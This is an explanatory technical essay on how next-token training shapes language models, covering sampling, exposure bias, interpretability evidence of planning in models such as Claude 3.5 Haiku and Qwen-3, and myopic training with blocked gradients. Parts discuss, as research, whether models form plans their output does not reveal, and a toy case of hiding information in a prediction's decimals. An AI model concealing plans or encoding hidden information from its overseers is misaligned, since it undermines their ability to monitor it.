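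Sampling draws each token according to its probability. If the predictor is perfect, sampled texts have the same distribution as real ones, so BG comes up 40 per cent of the time. Users often sharpen the probabilities first by lowering a setting called temperature, and the result depends on whether they sharpen the probabilities of tokens or of whole texts. Halving the temperature from 1 squares each token's probability and rescales the results, which raises the share of texts that begin with A from 60 to 69 per cent. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the five whole texts would lower that share to 36 per cent. Standard software sharpens token by token, so it can favour an opening that has many continuations over one that leads to the single most likely text. Here too, the difference comes from how the predictor is used and not from the training objective, since both calculations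 start from the same perfect predictor.

### Predicting later tokens separately

A model could also predict the token three places ahead without first choosing the tokens in between. *Dynamic Multi-Byte Prediction With Hierarchical Language Models* (2026) describes a version of multi-token prediction in which separate outputs predict each of the next few tokens from the same hidden state, independently of one another. At best, each output gives the marginal distribution for its own position, the probability of each token there averaged over whatever might come before it. The joint distribution instead gives the probability of each combination of tokens.

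Before a text in the example begins, the marginal distribution of the first token is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. For the second token, it is 0.4 for G and 0.15 for each of C, D, E and F. Although both distributions are exactly right, taking the most probable token from each gives AG, which never occurs. Sampling the two tokens independently produces an impossible text 48 per cent of the time. *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) gives an English example, in which a model that separately samples the two words of a poker hand's name may produce "high house".

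These failures occur even when the separate outputs reach their lowest possible loss, which is $0.673 + 1.505 = 2.178$ nats, compared with 1.505 for the next-token predictor. The difference is the information that the first token gives about the second, which the second output can't use because it isn't conditioned on the first token.

A perfect next-token predictor also determines the marginal distributions. The probability that G comes second is the sum of the probabilities of all the routes to it, here $0.6 \times 0 + 0.4 \times 1 = 0.4$. The marginals do not determine the joint distribution, since many different sets of texts share the same marginals. Summing over all the routes can take a lot of computation, however. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion ways to fill a gap of two tokens. *Efficient Joint Prediction of Multiple Future Tokens* (2025) gives this growth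 in the number of combinations as the reason for not modelling them all directly. So a network might predict the next token perfectly without having worked out anything about the hundredth in a form that one could easily read from it.

### Perfect predictors that nobody can build

The proof doesn't account for how much computation the probabilities require. Cao and Vempala give the example of completing the prompt "The prime factors of 49990139543 are". Computer scientists believe that no practical method can factor large enough numbers. Yet a program can easily generate such text by choosing two primes, multiplying them and printing the product before the factors. A left-to-right predictor receives the product first and must compute the factors from it.

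Next-token probabilities can describe the distribution of these texts exactly, but a model may be unable to compute them. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies limits of this kind for generators that must write tokens in order and can carry little or no private information from one step to the next. The limits apply even if the generator's designer knows the distribution completely, so better training cannot remove them. A generator that could insert tokens anywhere would avoid the factoring problem by writing the factors first, then inserting their product before them.

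Left-to-right prediction can thus be at a disadvantage on some long-range structure, but the next-token loss still reflects the difficulty. A model that can't factor the number gives a low probability to the first digits of the right answer, and would have a lower loss if it could work them out.

### How errors grow in generated text

Real models have errors in their next-token probabilities, and what those errors do depends on the contexts in which they occur. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the model's total error on whole texts into errors at each position:

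$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim p}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

The context $x_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The expectation is over contexts drawn from $p$, so an error counts in proportion to how often its context appears in real text. This is the total that training lowers, because teacher forcing always conditions the model on real text.

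In free-running generation the model sees its own text. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, measure the error there with the same sum but with the contexts drawn from $q$:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}_{x_{<t} \sim q}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, q(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right].$$

Suppose that the predictor that gives B a probability of 0.9 also gives G a probability of only 0.5 after B, although G always follows B. This mistake adds 0.693 nats of loss whenever a text begins with B. Real texts begin with B 40 per cent of the time, so the mistake adds 0.277 nats to the training loss. The model's own texts begin with B 90 per cent of the time, so it adds 0.624 nats to the error in use. A mistake in a context that never occurs in real text, like Model B's repetition, would add nothing to the training loss.

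An imperfect model is fairly likely to reach contexts unlike its training text. Zucchet and Linderman (2026) prove in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* that when next-token training has converged, the model's average uncertainty on the training text exceeds the true uncertainty by exactly the average error that remains. So the model spreads its probability too widely on average. Text sampled from it will sometimes contain a token that a human writer would not have used, and the model must then continue from a context less like its training text. Its next predictions may be worse, which makes another odd token more likely.

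Language models are trained on real contexts but generate from their own, a mismatch researchers call exposure bias. Arora and colleagues borrow bounds on its effect from the study of imitation learning, in which a system learns to act by copying an expert. If the average error per step on real text is $\epsilon$, the total over $T$ generated steps lies between $T\epsilon$, if errors don't lead to further errors, and $T^2\epsilon$, in the worst case. For an average error of 0.001 over 500 tokens, the bounds are 0.5 and 250, a range too wide to predict how any particular model will behave.

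Arora and colleagues measured how error accumulates in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 by having it continue Wikipedia passages up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a copy of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia as a stand-in for the true distribution. Accumulated error grew almost with the square of the length. The total was 61 per cent higher with greedy decoding, and 39 per cent higher with plain sampling, than it would have been without accumulation. The model's loss on real text does not reveal this, since it measures only the average error per step in real contexts. One weakness of the experiment is that the stand-in's own probabilities may be unreliable on strange generated text. More recently, *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) made the same comparison for a model trained to imitate a larger one, whose probabilities are known exactly, and also found a gap that widened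 with length.

This rapid growth isn't inevitable. Rohatgi and colleagues show that it matters whether the set of candidate models includes the true distribution. If it does, earlier results on the log loss guarantee that the gap between generated and real sequences shrinks as the training data grow, and the guarantee doesn't weaken for longer sequences. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) traces this kind of guarantee to using the log loss instead of a simple count of wrong actions. If the set doesn't include the true distribution, next-token training can produce a model whose squared distance from real sequences exceeds the best candidate's by a factor proportional to the sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that every objective that adds up token-by-token losses has this weakness. Another method of fitting the model avoids it in principle, but the computation is impractical.

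The second case is the realistic one for language models, since no network of limited size is likely to match the distribution of all human writing. A small enough error on the next token still limits the error over a moderate stretch. Suppose the model continues a real passage for $k$ tokens, and someone applies a yes-or-no test to the result, such as whether the brackets match. Cao and Vempala show that, averaged over positions in real texts, the rate at which the model's continuations pass the test differs from the rate for real continuations by at most

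$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\delta}{2}},$$

where $\delta$ is the model's excess loss per token, in nats, above that of a perfect predictor. With an excess of 0.001, the two rates differ by at most 10 percentage points over 20 tokens. Over 2,000 tokens the formula allows a difference of 100 points, so it guarantees nothing.

Their main theorem does not require the excess loss to be small. They show that if a test can distinguish the model's continuations from real ones, then a somewhat larger model can achieve a lower next-token loss by giving less probability to the continuations that the test classifies as the model's. So if a modest increase in size would barely lower the loss, no reasonably small test can reliably distinguish the model's continuations from real ones over $k$ tokens. Minimising the loss makes all such tests unreliable at once, so nobody has to know which ones matter.

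The theorem concerns recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for each size. The networks may also take exponentially longer to run as $k$ grows. The theorem supports the view that next-token training rewards long-range coherence, but does not show that ordinary training achieves it. Fixing a long-range flaw may also reduce the loss very little. By the bound above, a flaw that changes how often 20-token passages pass some test by 10 percentage points must raise the loss by at least 0.001 nats per token, but the increase need not be much larger. A model could therefore have a loss very close to the minimum and still write continuations with faults that a reader would notice.

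## Thinking about later words in order to predict the next one

Writers choose words with later words in mind, so a model that made no predictions about the rest of a sentence would often predict the next word badly. The next-token loss therefore rewards looking ahead, even though it scores only the prediction of the next token.

### "A" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested language models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word is probably "a" or "an", and which one depends on the word after it. For a context $c$,

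$$P(\text{an} \mid c) = \sum_{w} P(\text{an}, w \mid c),$$

where $w$ ranges over the words that could follow "an". If the writer goes on to "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "an auditor" with probability 0.1 and "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.2, then "an" has a probability of 0.8.

Hanna and Ameisen's data include descriptions of 108 professions, of which 22 take "an". A predictor that used only this proportion would give "an" a probability of 0.20 and have an average loss of 0.51 nats on the article. A predictor that could identify each profession from its description would have a loss near zero. Looking ahead to the noun therefore reduces the loss on the article, even if the model gets no better at predicting the noun itself.

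However, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives the article, not on how the model arrives at it. A network could learn that "financial records is" tends to come before "an" without representing "accountant". Researchers have to examine a model's internal computation to find out whether it looks ahead.

### A chess move

Suppose a text records a chess game between strong players, and White can take an undefended queen, but doing so lets Black give checkmate. Strong players would take the queen in this position only one time in fifty. They nearly always take undefended queens in general, so a predictor that doesn't work out Black's reply might give the capture a probability of 95 per cent. Its expected loss on whether White takes the queen would then be 2.94 nats. A predictor that worked out Black's reply could reduce that loss to 0.10 nats.

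White makes the move to avoid a checkmate, so the checkmate will probably never appear in the text. Lookahead can therefore involve continuations that don't happen, and a researcher who searched the model's hidden states only for the moves that came next would miss these. There is some evidence that networks learn to look ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) cites 2024 work by Jenner and colleagues, who found a learned look-ahead mechanism inside a chess-playing network.

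### Whether lookahead counts as non-myopic

Some people take the article example as proof that language models are not myopic. They argue that a model that considered only the next token could do no better than predict "a" and "an" according to their general frequencies. Others reply that the model works out "accountant" only to reduce its loss on "an", which a myopic model would also do.

The two sides disagree only about what "myopic" means, so they can agree on everything the model computes. Lookahead shows that a model isn't myopic if "myopic" means representing nothing beyond the next token, but not under Murphy and Megan's definition, which concerns accepting a higher loss now in exchange for a lower one later.

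In the article example, a model that gave up some accuracy on the next word to make later words easier to predict would give "an" more than its true probability, because fewer professions take "an" and the noun is usually easier to guess after it. Lookahead, whatever people call it, matters to anyone worried that a model could form plans that its output doesn't reveal. The worry that a model will steer text towards easy passages depends instead on whether it gives up accuracy in this way.

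### Three kinds of evidence

Studies of planning inside language models report three different findings, often under the same name:

- **Decodability:** a researcher can read something about later text from an earlier hidden state.
- **Forward planning:** changing the hidden state changes the later text in a predictable way.
- **Backward planning:** the hidden state also leads the model to choose earlier words that prepare for the later one.

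Hanna and Ameisen call something planning only if it includes both forward and backward planning. In their example, "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning. Backward planning would mean that the model chose "is" because of "Austin", but it probably did not, since it can predict "is" without knowing the capital.

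### Reading later words from a hidden state

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to recover several upcoming tokens from a single hidden state of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. For example, after "Madison Square Garden is located in", the state at "in" should lead to "New", and they tested whether it also contained "York". Their best method copied the state into a run of the model on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to bring out this information. At the best layers, this method predicted the token after next with over 48 per cent accuracy.

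That figure should be compared with a baseline, since "York" often follows "New" in any text. A table of which token most often follows which scored 20.1 per cent. But this baseline is rather weak, because the method used more than the copied state. Pal and colleagues had already added "New" to the prompt when they tested for "York", and GPT-J is much better than a table at continuing from "New". They also trained simple linear models that received only the hidden state. At layer 14, where the best method peaked, these models scored between 12 and 29 per cent on most types of token.

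The test also favoured predictable text, because Pal and colleagues used only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. The best method's accuracy ranged from 26 per cent where GPT-J was least confident about the next token to 95 per cent where it was most confident. Copying a state into a different prompt is an intervention, but it shows what the state can do there, not what GPT-J does with it in the original prompt.

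Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained probes, which are small networks that predict some property from a hidden state, on states recorded before the model had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response, including its length, the number of steps in a solution, the animal in a story and the answer the model would choose after explaining its reasoning. They beat random guessing on the categorical properties, and they still worked on prompts from other datasets. The models ranged from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and within each model family the probes were more accurate on larger models.

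Random guessing is a weak baseline here, because a request for twenty examples will get a longer answer than a request for one, and a probe could pick up this difference from any hidden state that records the request. A stricter baseline would predict the same property from the prompt's wording alone. Hanna and Ameisen point out that even perfect decoding doesn't have to mean the model is planning, since a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that was writing 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on.

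They repeated the story experiment and tested whether the model used the information the probe had found. For Llama-3-8B, the probe's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was 0.6 to 0.7 for a choice of four animals. They then replaced the model's states at the end of one prompt, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In every model they tested, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. The information might also be stored at earlier positions, which this test did not change. But the sentences gave little sign of preparation. For example, one story introduced "a small, curious fox", a description that could fit many other animals.

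Ma and Rui used a stronger control when they studied rhyming couplets. They first trained probes to predict later tokens in ordinary text. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead it was no better than guessing from how often each token occurs. In couplets, the rhyming word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better than that. They also outperformed probes at the first word of the second line, which is closer to the rhyme, and this advantage was largest in the largest models. So the information is concentrated at a point where a plan would be useful. Ma and Rui caution that the representation at the line break may have picked up the sound of the previous word through attention, without the model ever using it there.

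### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence that a model uses such information comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's study of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

To see how a language model writes a rhyming poem, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for part of the network that expresses its computation in 30 million features, many of which respond to a single recognisable concept. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. Suppressing the "rabbit" features in the original model made it end the line with "habit" instead. The researchers also suppressed both words and added a feature for "green" from another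 poem, which changed the last word only when they did this at the line break.

The researchers also found that the model plans backward, choosing earlier words to lead to the planned last word. They traced the word "like" back through the network to features for comparisons, which the "rabbit" features had promoted. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model changed the wording before the last word to suit "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" at the planning position, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70 per cent of the time. After "Boxes of books, a reader's delight", injecting "green" produced "Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green", which no longer rhymes but leads naturally to its last word.

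Some of this could be association rather than preparation. Features for "rabbit" might make words such as "hop" more likely, as any mention of rabbits would, even if the model were not arranging the line to end with "rabbit". The word "like" is harder to explain this way, because it has no special connection with rabbits. But that is one example, and Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as proof that a mechanism exists, not as a measure of how common it is. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some features.

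### Rhymes in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, used a simpler method on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's hidden states at the end of first lines with one rhyme, then did the same for another rhyme. They added a multiple of the difference to the model's hidden state at a single token. When they did this at the last word of the first line, most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

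This is weaker evidence of planning than it sounds. The last word of the first line determines the rhyme, so altering its hidden state is much like altering the word. A model that wrote the second line without planning, and used the rhyme only when predicting the last word, would respond in the same way. An effect at the line break is stronger evidence, because the model must have moved information about the rhyme there before using it. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

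Ma and Rui obtained a similar result by replacing hidden states with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the state at the last word before the line break worked when done in early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Replacing the state at the line break then became effective, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme 63 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 48 to 78 per cent, from only five pairs of prompts). In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the state at the line break had almost no effect in any layer, although probes could detect the rhyme there. Probes alone would have suggested that all three models used the information at the line break.

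A model that consults the last word throughout could still choose its intermediate words to suit the rhyme. To test for this, Maar and colleagues took second lines that the models had written, removed the first line and the final word, and had the model supply a new final word. If the model had chosen the earlier words to lead to "trick", the new word should tend to rhyme with "trick" even without the first line. In all 23 models, the new word had the intended rhyme more often than chance, which they estimated from how often other rhymes appeared. A shared topic might explain part of this, since a first line about night may lead to a second line about darkness. But when the models were steered toward a different rhyme with the first line unchanged, their second lines led to the new rhyme nearly as often.

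Hanna and Ameisen found much less backward planning in Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters. When they changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, and the intermediate words changed too. The largest model normally rhymed about 60 per cent of the time. They then removed the last word from the original and new lines and let the model finish each one while still steering it towards the new rhyme. It was equally likely to produce that rhyme after either line, so the new wording hadn't made the rhyme easier to reach. In the mechanism they traced, the model writes most of the line with little planning, until features that detect the approaching end of the line make it look back for the rhyme.

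These results conflict less than they appear to, because the tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so their test could detect even a slight tendency in the wording towards the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model, so it could find the rhyme at the last moment regardless of the line's wording. Qwen-3 may therefore write lines whose wording slightly favours a particular rhyme, but still choose the rhyme mostly at the end.

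Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, found no planning when they gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B. They counted a feature as planning only if it represented a later token and suppressing it removed that token from the text, as well as changing the next token and at least one token in between. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word. This shows that a model can rhyme without planning, but a single couplet can't show that small models never plan.

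### Articles, verbs and code

Backward planning is easier to demonstrate over a distance of one word. Hanna and Ameisen examined the internals of five Qwen-3 models. All five predicted "a" when a sentence needed it, but only the 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed it. The two smallest always predicted "a". In the sentence about financial records, features for "accountant" were active in the largest model before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where a model had failed to predict it. Boosting random features did not have this effect.

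To test whether the "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" directly, as a fixed association, Hanna and Ameisen boosted them while freezing all the other features. The effect became much weaker, so most of it must pass through an intermediate step, in which the planned noun activates features that promote the right article.

Another of their tasks shows that a model can work out a later word without using it to choose an earlier one. If there were five dogs and four left, the correct continuation of "Now there" is "is 1". The smaller models mostly chose "are", but when Hanna and Ameisen supplied the verb, the models gave the correct number, even after the wrong verb. On a Spanish task with "el" and "la", the interventions had little effect, mainly because the models had few planning features for it.

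Maar and colleagues tested how models choose between the articles "a" and "an" when answering questions, using pairs of nouns such as "eye" and "heart". In all 23 models, changing the hidden state at the question mark to favour one noun shifted both the noun and the article before it.

Nainani and colleagues selected 60 basic programming problems that Gemma-2-2B could solve, and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes on successive tokens. In one problem, the program had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which has index 1 in Python. While the model was predicting the comma after the list's name, a feature for the later "1" was already active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. They left some cases undecided, such as when the later token already appeared in the prompt or when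 the intervention turned the output into nonsense.

| Study | Models | Decodability | Forward planning | Backward planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pal and colleagues | GPT-J, 6B | Yes | Only in a different prompt | Not tested |
| Dong and colleagues | Four families, 1.5B–72B | Yes, for whole responses | Rare in Hanna and Ameisen's follow-up | Not tested |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | In about half of poems | Yes | Yes, in selected cases |
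| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Yes, in code | Sometimes, in code | Sometimes, in code |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B–32B | Not the focus | Yes | Articles, and above chance in rhymes |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6B–14B | Yes | Yes, in larger models | Articles and verbs, little in rhymes |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70B | Yes, clearest in larger models | At the line break, only Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |

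### What a planned rhyme says about incentives

A model could learn to plan rhymes from next-token training alone. A poet who has decided to end a line with "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to lead up to it. A model that guesses the rhyme early can therefore predict those words better, which lowers its loss on each of them. It never has to accept a worse prediction of one word to get a better prediction of another. When the model writes its own couplet, the same computation makes it write towards a rhyme.

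To show that a model makes this exchange, researchers would have to find that it overestimates the probability of words that make later text easier to predict. None of these experiments does that. The smallest Qwen-3 models make the opposite error with articles, choosing "a" where "an" would narrow down the noun, probably because they default to the more common article when they fail to look ahead.

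The experiments also don't establish which part of the loss produced a plan. The "rabbit" features at the line break help to predict "like", but they may not help to predict "His", the first word of the next line. If so, the model computed them there to help predictions at later positions, which is pre-caching and not lookahead in the strict sense. Interventions on a trained model cannot settle this, because they don't change how it was trained.

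Next-token training does not account for everything in these models. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial product, and most of Hanna and Ameisen's experiments used models with further training to follow instructions. The best evidence about next-token training comes from base models, which have not had that further training. Maar and colleagues found planning in base models, although generally less than in the instruction-tuned versions. Nainani and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning refines planning that the base model already does. In Hanna and Ameisen's experiments, most of the base models did slightly better than the tuned ones on the article task but much worse on the "is" and "are" task.

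An incentive to look ahead can also be too weak to produce much planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn, because each kind needs its own mechanism, and that models learn it only after exhausting simpler ways to lower their loss. As models grow, they seem to plan for articles before they plan for couplets, which fits with articles being more common. Teacher forcing may weaken the incentive further, because a model that fails to predict "an" is still given the correct article before it predicts "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen therefore suggest that models may face more pressure to plan if they learn from their own output, including its mistakes, as in some forms of reinforcement learning.

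## How later tokens shape earlier computation, and what happens when that signal is cut

Researchers can test whether a model prepares features such as "rabbit" for later words by changing how it is trained. Normally, the gradient from each prediction's error also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Researchers can train a second model with that part of the gradient blocked and measure how much worse it predicts than the first.

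### How an error reaches an earlier position

Suppose a training text contains "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", and after "in" the model gives "Paris" a probability of only 0.25. To make this prediction, the model attended to the position of "Tower" and used what the lower layers had stored there. The software finds the gradient by working back through the same calculation, from the probability of "Paris" to the hidden state at "in", then through attention to the numbers stored at "Tower", and then to the parameters that produced those numbers.

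Suppose attention gives the position of "Tower" a weight of 0.5, so that one of the numbers stored there, $v$, adds $0.5v$ to the model's score for "Paris". Raising the correct token's score changes the loss at a rate of $-(1 - 0.25) = -0.75$. Raising $v$ therefore changes the loss on "Paris" at a rate of $0.5 \times -0.75 = -0.375$, and training increases $v$. If a higher $v$ also made "is" harder to predict after "Tower", at a rate of 0.1, the two effects would add up to $-0.275$, and training would still increase $v$. But if attention gave the position a weight of zero, the error on "Paris" would not affect $v$.

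For the general formula, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the parameters. Let $\ell_j$ be the expected loss on the prediction that the model makes at position $j$, and let $\ell$ be the sum of these losses over all $n$ positions. Wu and colleagues write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta\, \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j ,$$

with all the copies set equal to $\theta$. The terms with $j = i$ adjust the computation at a position to improve that position's own prediction. The terms with $j > i$ adjust it to improve later predictions. There are no terms with $j < i$, because a position cannot read from later ones. A text of 64 tokens has 64 terms of the $j = i$ kind and 2,016 of the $j > i$ kind, though many of the latter may be tiny.

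*The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) splits the gradient in the same way and points out that both parts pass through the same hidden state, so training shapes that state for two jobs at once. The output of the last layer is an exception, since no later position reads it. Although each term of the loss scores a single next token, training therefore also adjusts a position's computation to help predict later tokens.

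### When one prediction suffers for another

Caspar Oesterheld, in a comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, described a small model that shows which parts of a network can trade one prediction for another. The data are triplets $(x, z_1, z_2)$, and the task is to predict $z_1$ from $x$, then $z_2$ from $x$ and $z_1$. The model has three components:

$$y = f(x), \qquad \hat z_1 = g_1(y), \qquad \hat z_2 = g_2(y, z_1).$$

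The shared component $f$ interprets $x$, and both predictions use the result. In a transformer, $f$ corresponds to the computation at one position that later positions can read. $g_1$ corresponds to the remaining steps that produce that position's prediction, and $g_2$ to the computation at the next position. Under teacher forcing, $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ rather than the model's guess. Training adjusts $g_1$ to reduce the loss on $z_1$, $g_2$ to reduce the loss on $z_2$, and $f$ to reduce both.

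To put numbers on this, suppose $x$ consists of two independent coin flips, $u$ and $v$. The value $z_1$ matches $u$ 60 per cent of the time, and $z_2$ always matches $v$. The best expected losses, in nats, depend on what $f$ can pass on:

| What $f$ passes on | Loss on $z_1$ | Loss on $z_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u$ only | 0.673 | 0.693 | 1.366 |
| $v$ only | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Both | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

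If $f$ has room for only one flip, ordinary training favours passing on $v$. This worsens the prediction of $z_1$ by 0.020 nats but improves the prediction of $z_2$ by 0.693 nats. If $f$ has room for both flips, it can pass on $v$ without worsening the prediction of $z_1$, which agrees with the proof that an ideal predictor faces no trade-off between near and distant tokens.

Limited capacity in $g_2$ doesn't give $g_1$ a reason to do the same. In Oesterheld's example, $x$ is a whole number, $z_1$ is the $x$-th Fibonacci number, and $z_2$ is the next one. Suppose $g_2$ is too small to compute Fibonacci numbers by itself. For $x = 10$, the right answers are 55 and 89, and $g_1$ could in principle help by answering 55.0000000000034, which hides the previous Fibonacci number, 34, in the decimals. $g_2$ could then add 55 and 34 to get 89. But $g_2$ receives the true value, 55, instead of $g_1$'s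 answer, so the altered answer only raises the loss on $z_1$.

The result for $g_1$ would hold even if $g_2$ received the model's own guess during training, provided that the loss on $z_2$ did not adjust $g_1$. The result for $f$ would change, because $f$ could then lower the loss on $z_2` by leading $g_1$ to produce guesses that helped $g_2$, unless the software also blocked the gradient from reaching $f$ through $g_1$. Under teacher forcing, $f$ can divide its capacity between the two predictions but cannot lower the loss on $z_2$ by influencing $g_1$'s output.

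Unlike the model, real transformers use the same weights at every position, so $g_1$ and $g_2$ share parameters, and a change that helps one can disturb the other.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and the myopia gap

A hidden state may contain information that helps later predictions for two reasons. In pre-caching, the model computes features at one position because they will help later, even if they are useless at that position. In what Wu and colleagues call breadcrumbs, the features that are best for the current prediction also help later ones. In the coin example, a network that passed on $v$ would be pre-caching. If the same flip determined both $z_1$ and $z_2$, passing on its result would be an example of breadcrumbs.

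To tell these apart, they define a myopic model, in which no position could improve its own prediction by computing something different, given what the earlier positions have computed. If each position had its own parameters, the condition would be

$$\tilde\theta_i \in \arg\min_{\theta_i}\, \ell_i(\tilde\theta_1, \ldots, \tilde\theta_{i-1}, \theta_i) \quad \text{for every } i.$$

With shared parameters, one cannot simply minimise each $\ell_i$, because changing the parameters also changes the earlier hidden states that position $i$ reads. The definition therefore holds the earlier computation fixed:

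$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta, \theta).$$

The last argument is the parameters used at the present position, and the others are those used at earlier ones. If $M$ is the set of all $\tilde\theta$ that meet this condition, the myopia gap is

$$\min_{\tilde\theta \in M} \ell(\tilde\theta, \ldots, \tilde\theta) \; - \; \min_{\theta} \ell(\theta, \ldots, \theta).$$

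The gap can't be negative, because the second minimum covers every model, including the myopic ones. In the coin example with room for one flip, a myopic $f$ passes on $u$, and the gap is $1.366 - 0.693 = 0.673$ nats.

A small gap means that a model could do nearly as well without pre-caching, but the ordinary model may still be pre-caching, because a much worse prediction at one position can be offset by a much better one at another. Suppose that $z_1$ matches $u$ 90 per cent of the time and $z_2$ matches $v$ 91 per cent of the time. With room for only one flip, ordinary training still favours $v$. A myopic model carries $u$ forward instead, which makes its prediction of $z_1$ better by 0.368 nats and its prediction of $z_2$ worse by 0.391. The gap is only 0.023 nats, although the ordinary model has given up nearly all the information it could have had about $z_1$.

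The local myopia bonus measures this sacrifice directly. For a trained model with parameters $\theta^*$, it is

$$\max_{\theta}\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\, \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*) - \ell_i(\theta^*, \ldots, \theta^*, \theta)\, \big],$$

which is how much the predictions would improve if each position could concentrate on its own token while still reading the hidden states that the ordinary model had prepared. In the second coin example, the prediction of $z_1$ could improve by 0.368 nats in this way, so the bonus reveals a trade that the gap conceals.

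### Blocking the gradient

Myopic training removes the terms with $j > i$ from the gradient. During prediction, later positions still use information from earlier ones, but the gradient calculation treats the earlier hidden states as constants, an operation called stop-gradient. An error on "Paris" can still change how the model finds and uses information at "in", but not what it stores at "Tower".

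A myopically trained model can therefore use all of the preceding text, but its training doesn't reward preparing for later predictions. Wu and colleagues prove that this training produces a model that is myopic by their definition. The proof assumes that the loss has only one minimum, which is not true of neural networks, and that the loss depends more on the parameters at the present position than on those at earlier ones. It is therefore a reason to expect myopic training to work as intended, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular run will.

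### A task that requires preparation

To find out whether transformers can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues invented a task in which it is nearly indispensable. At each of 64 positions the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It must output

$$y_n = z_n \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i}) + (1 - z_n)\, x_n .$$

The answer is the number just received when the switch is off, and a sum of sines of the previous ten numbers when it is on. The sine of the current number is therefore never needed to compute the answer at its own position.

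A two-layer transformer can solve this by computing $\sin(10 x_n)$ at every position in its first layer, then collecting the previous ten results in its second. If the first layer doesn't compute the sines, the second has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all ten sines in one step, which is much harder for a network of the same size.

They trained two-layer models on 30 million sequences for each of four values of $p$. The table shows the error divided by $p$, because the sum is needed only when the switch is on. Always answering zero scores 1.26 on this measure.

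| Training | $p = 0.01$ | $p = 0.1$ | $p = 0.3$ | $p = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The ordinary model learned to compute the sines even at $p = 0.01$. At that setting, a given sine is useless about 90% of the time, because the switch stays off for the next ten positions with probability $0.99^{10} \approx 0.90$.

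Linear probes confirmed how the ordinary models did this. After the first layer, the hidden state contained the sine of the current number but not the sines of earlier numbers, and after the second layer it contained information about all of these sines. The probes could not have computed the sines, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear relationship. The myopic models seemed to be using a rough version of the harder method.

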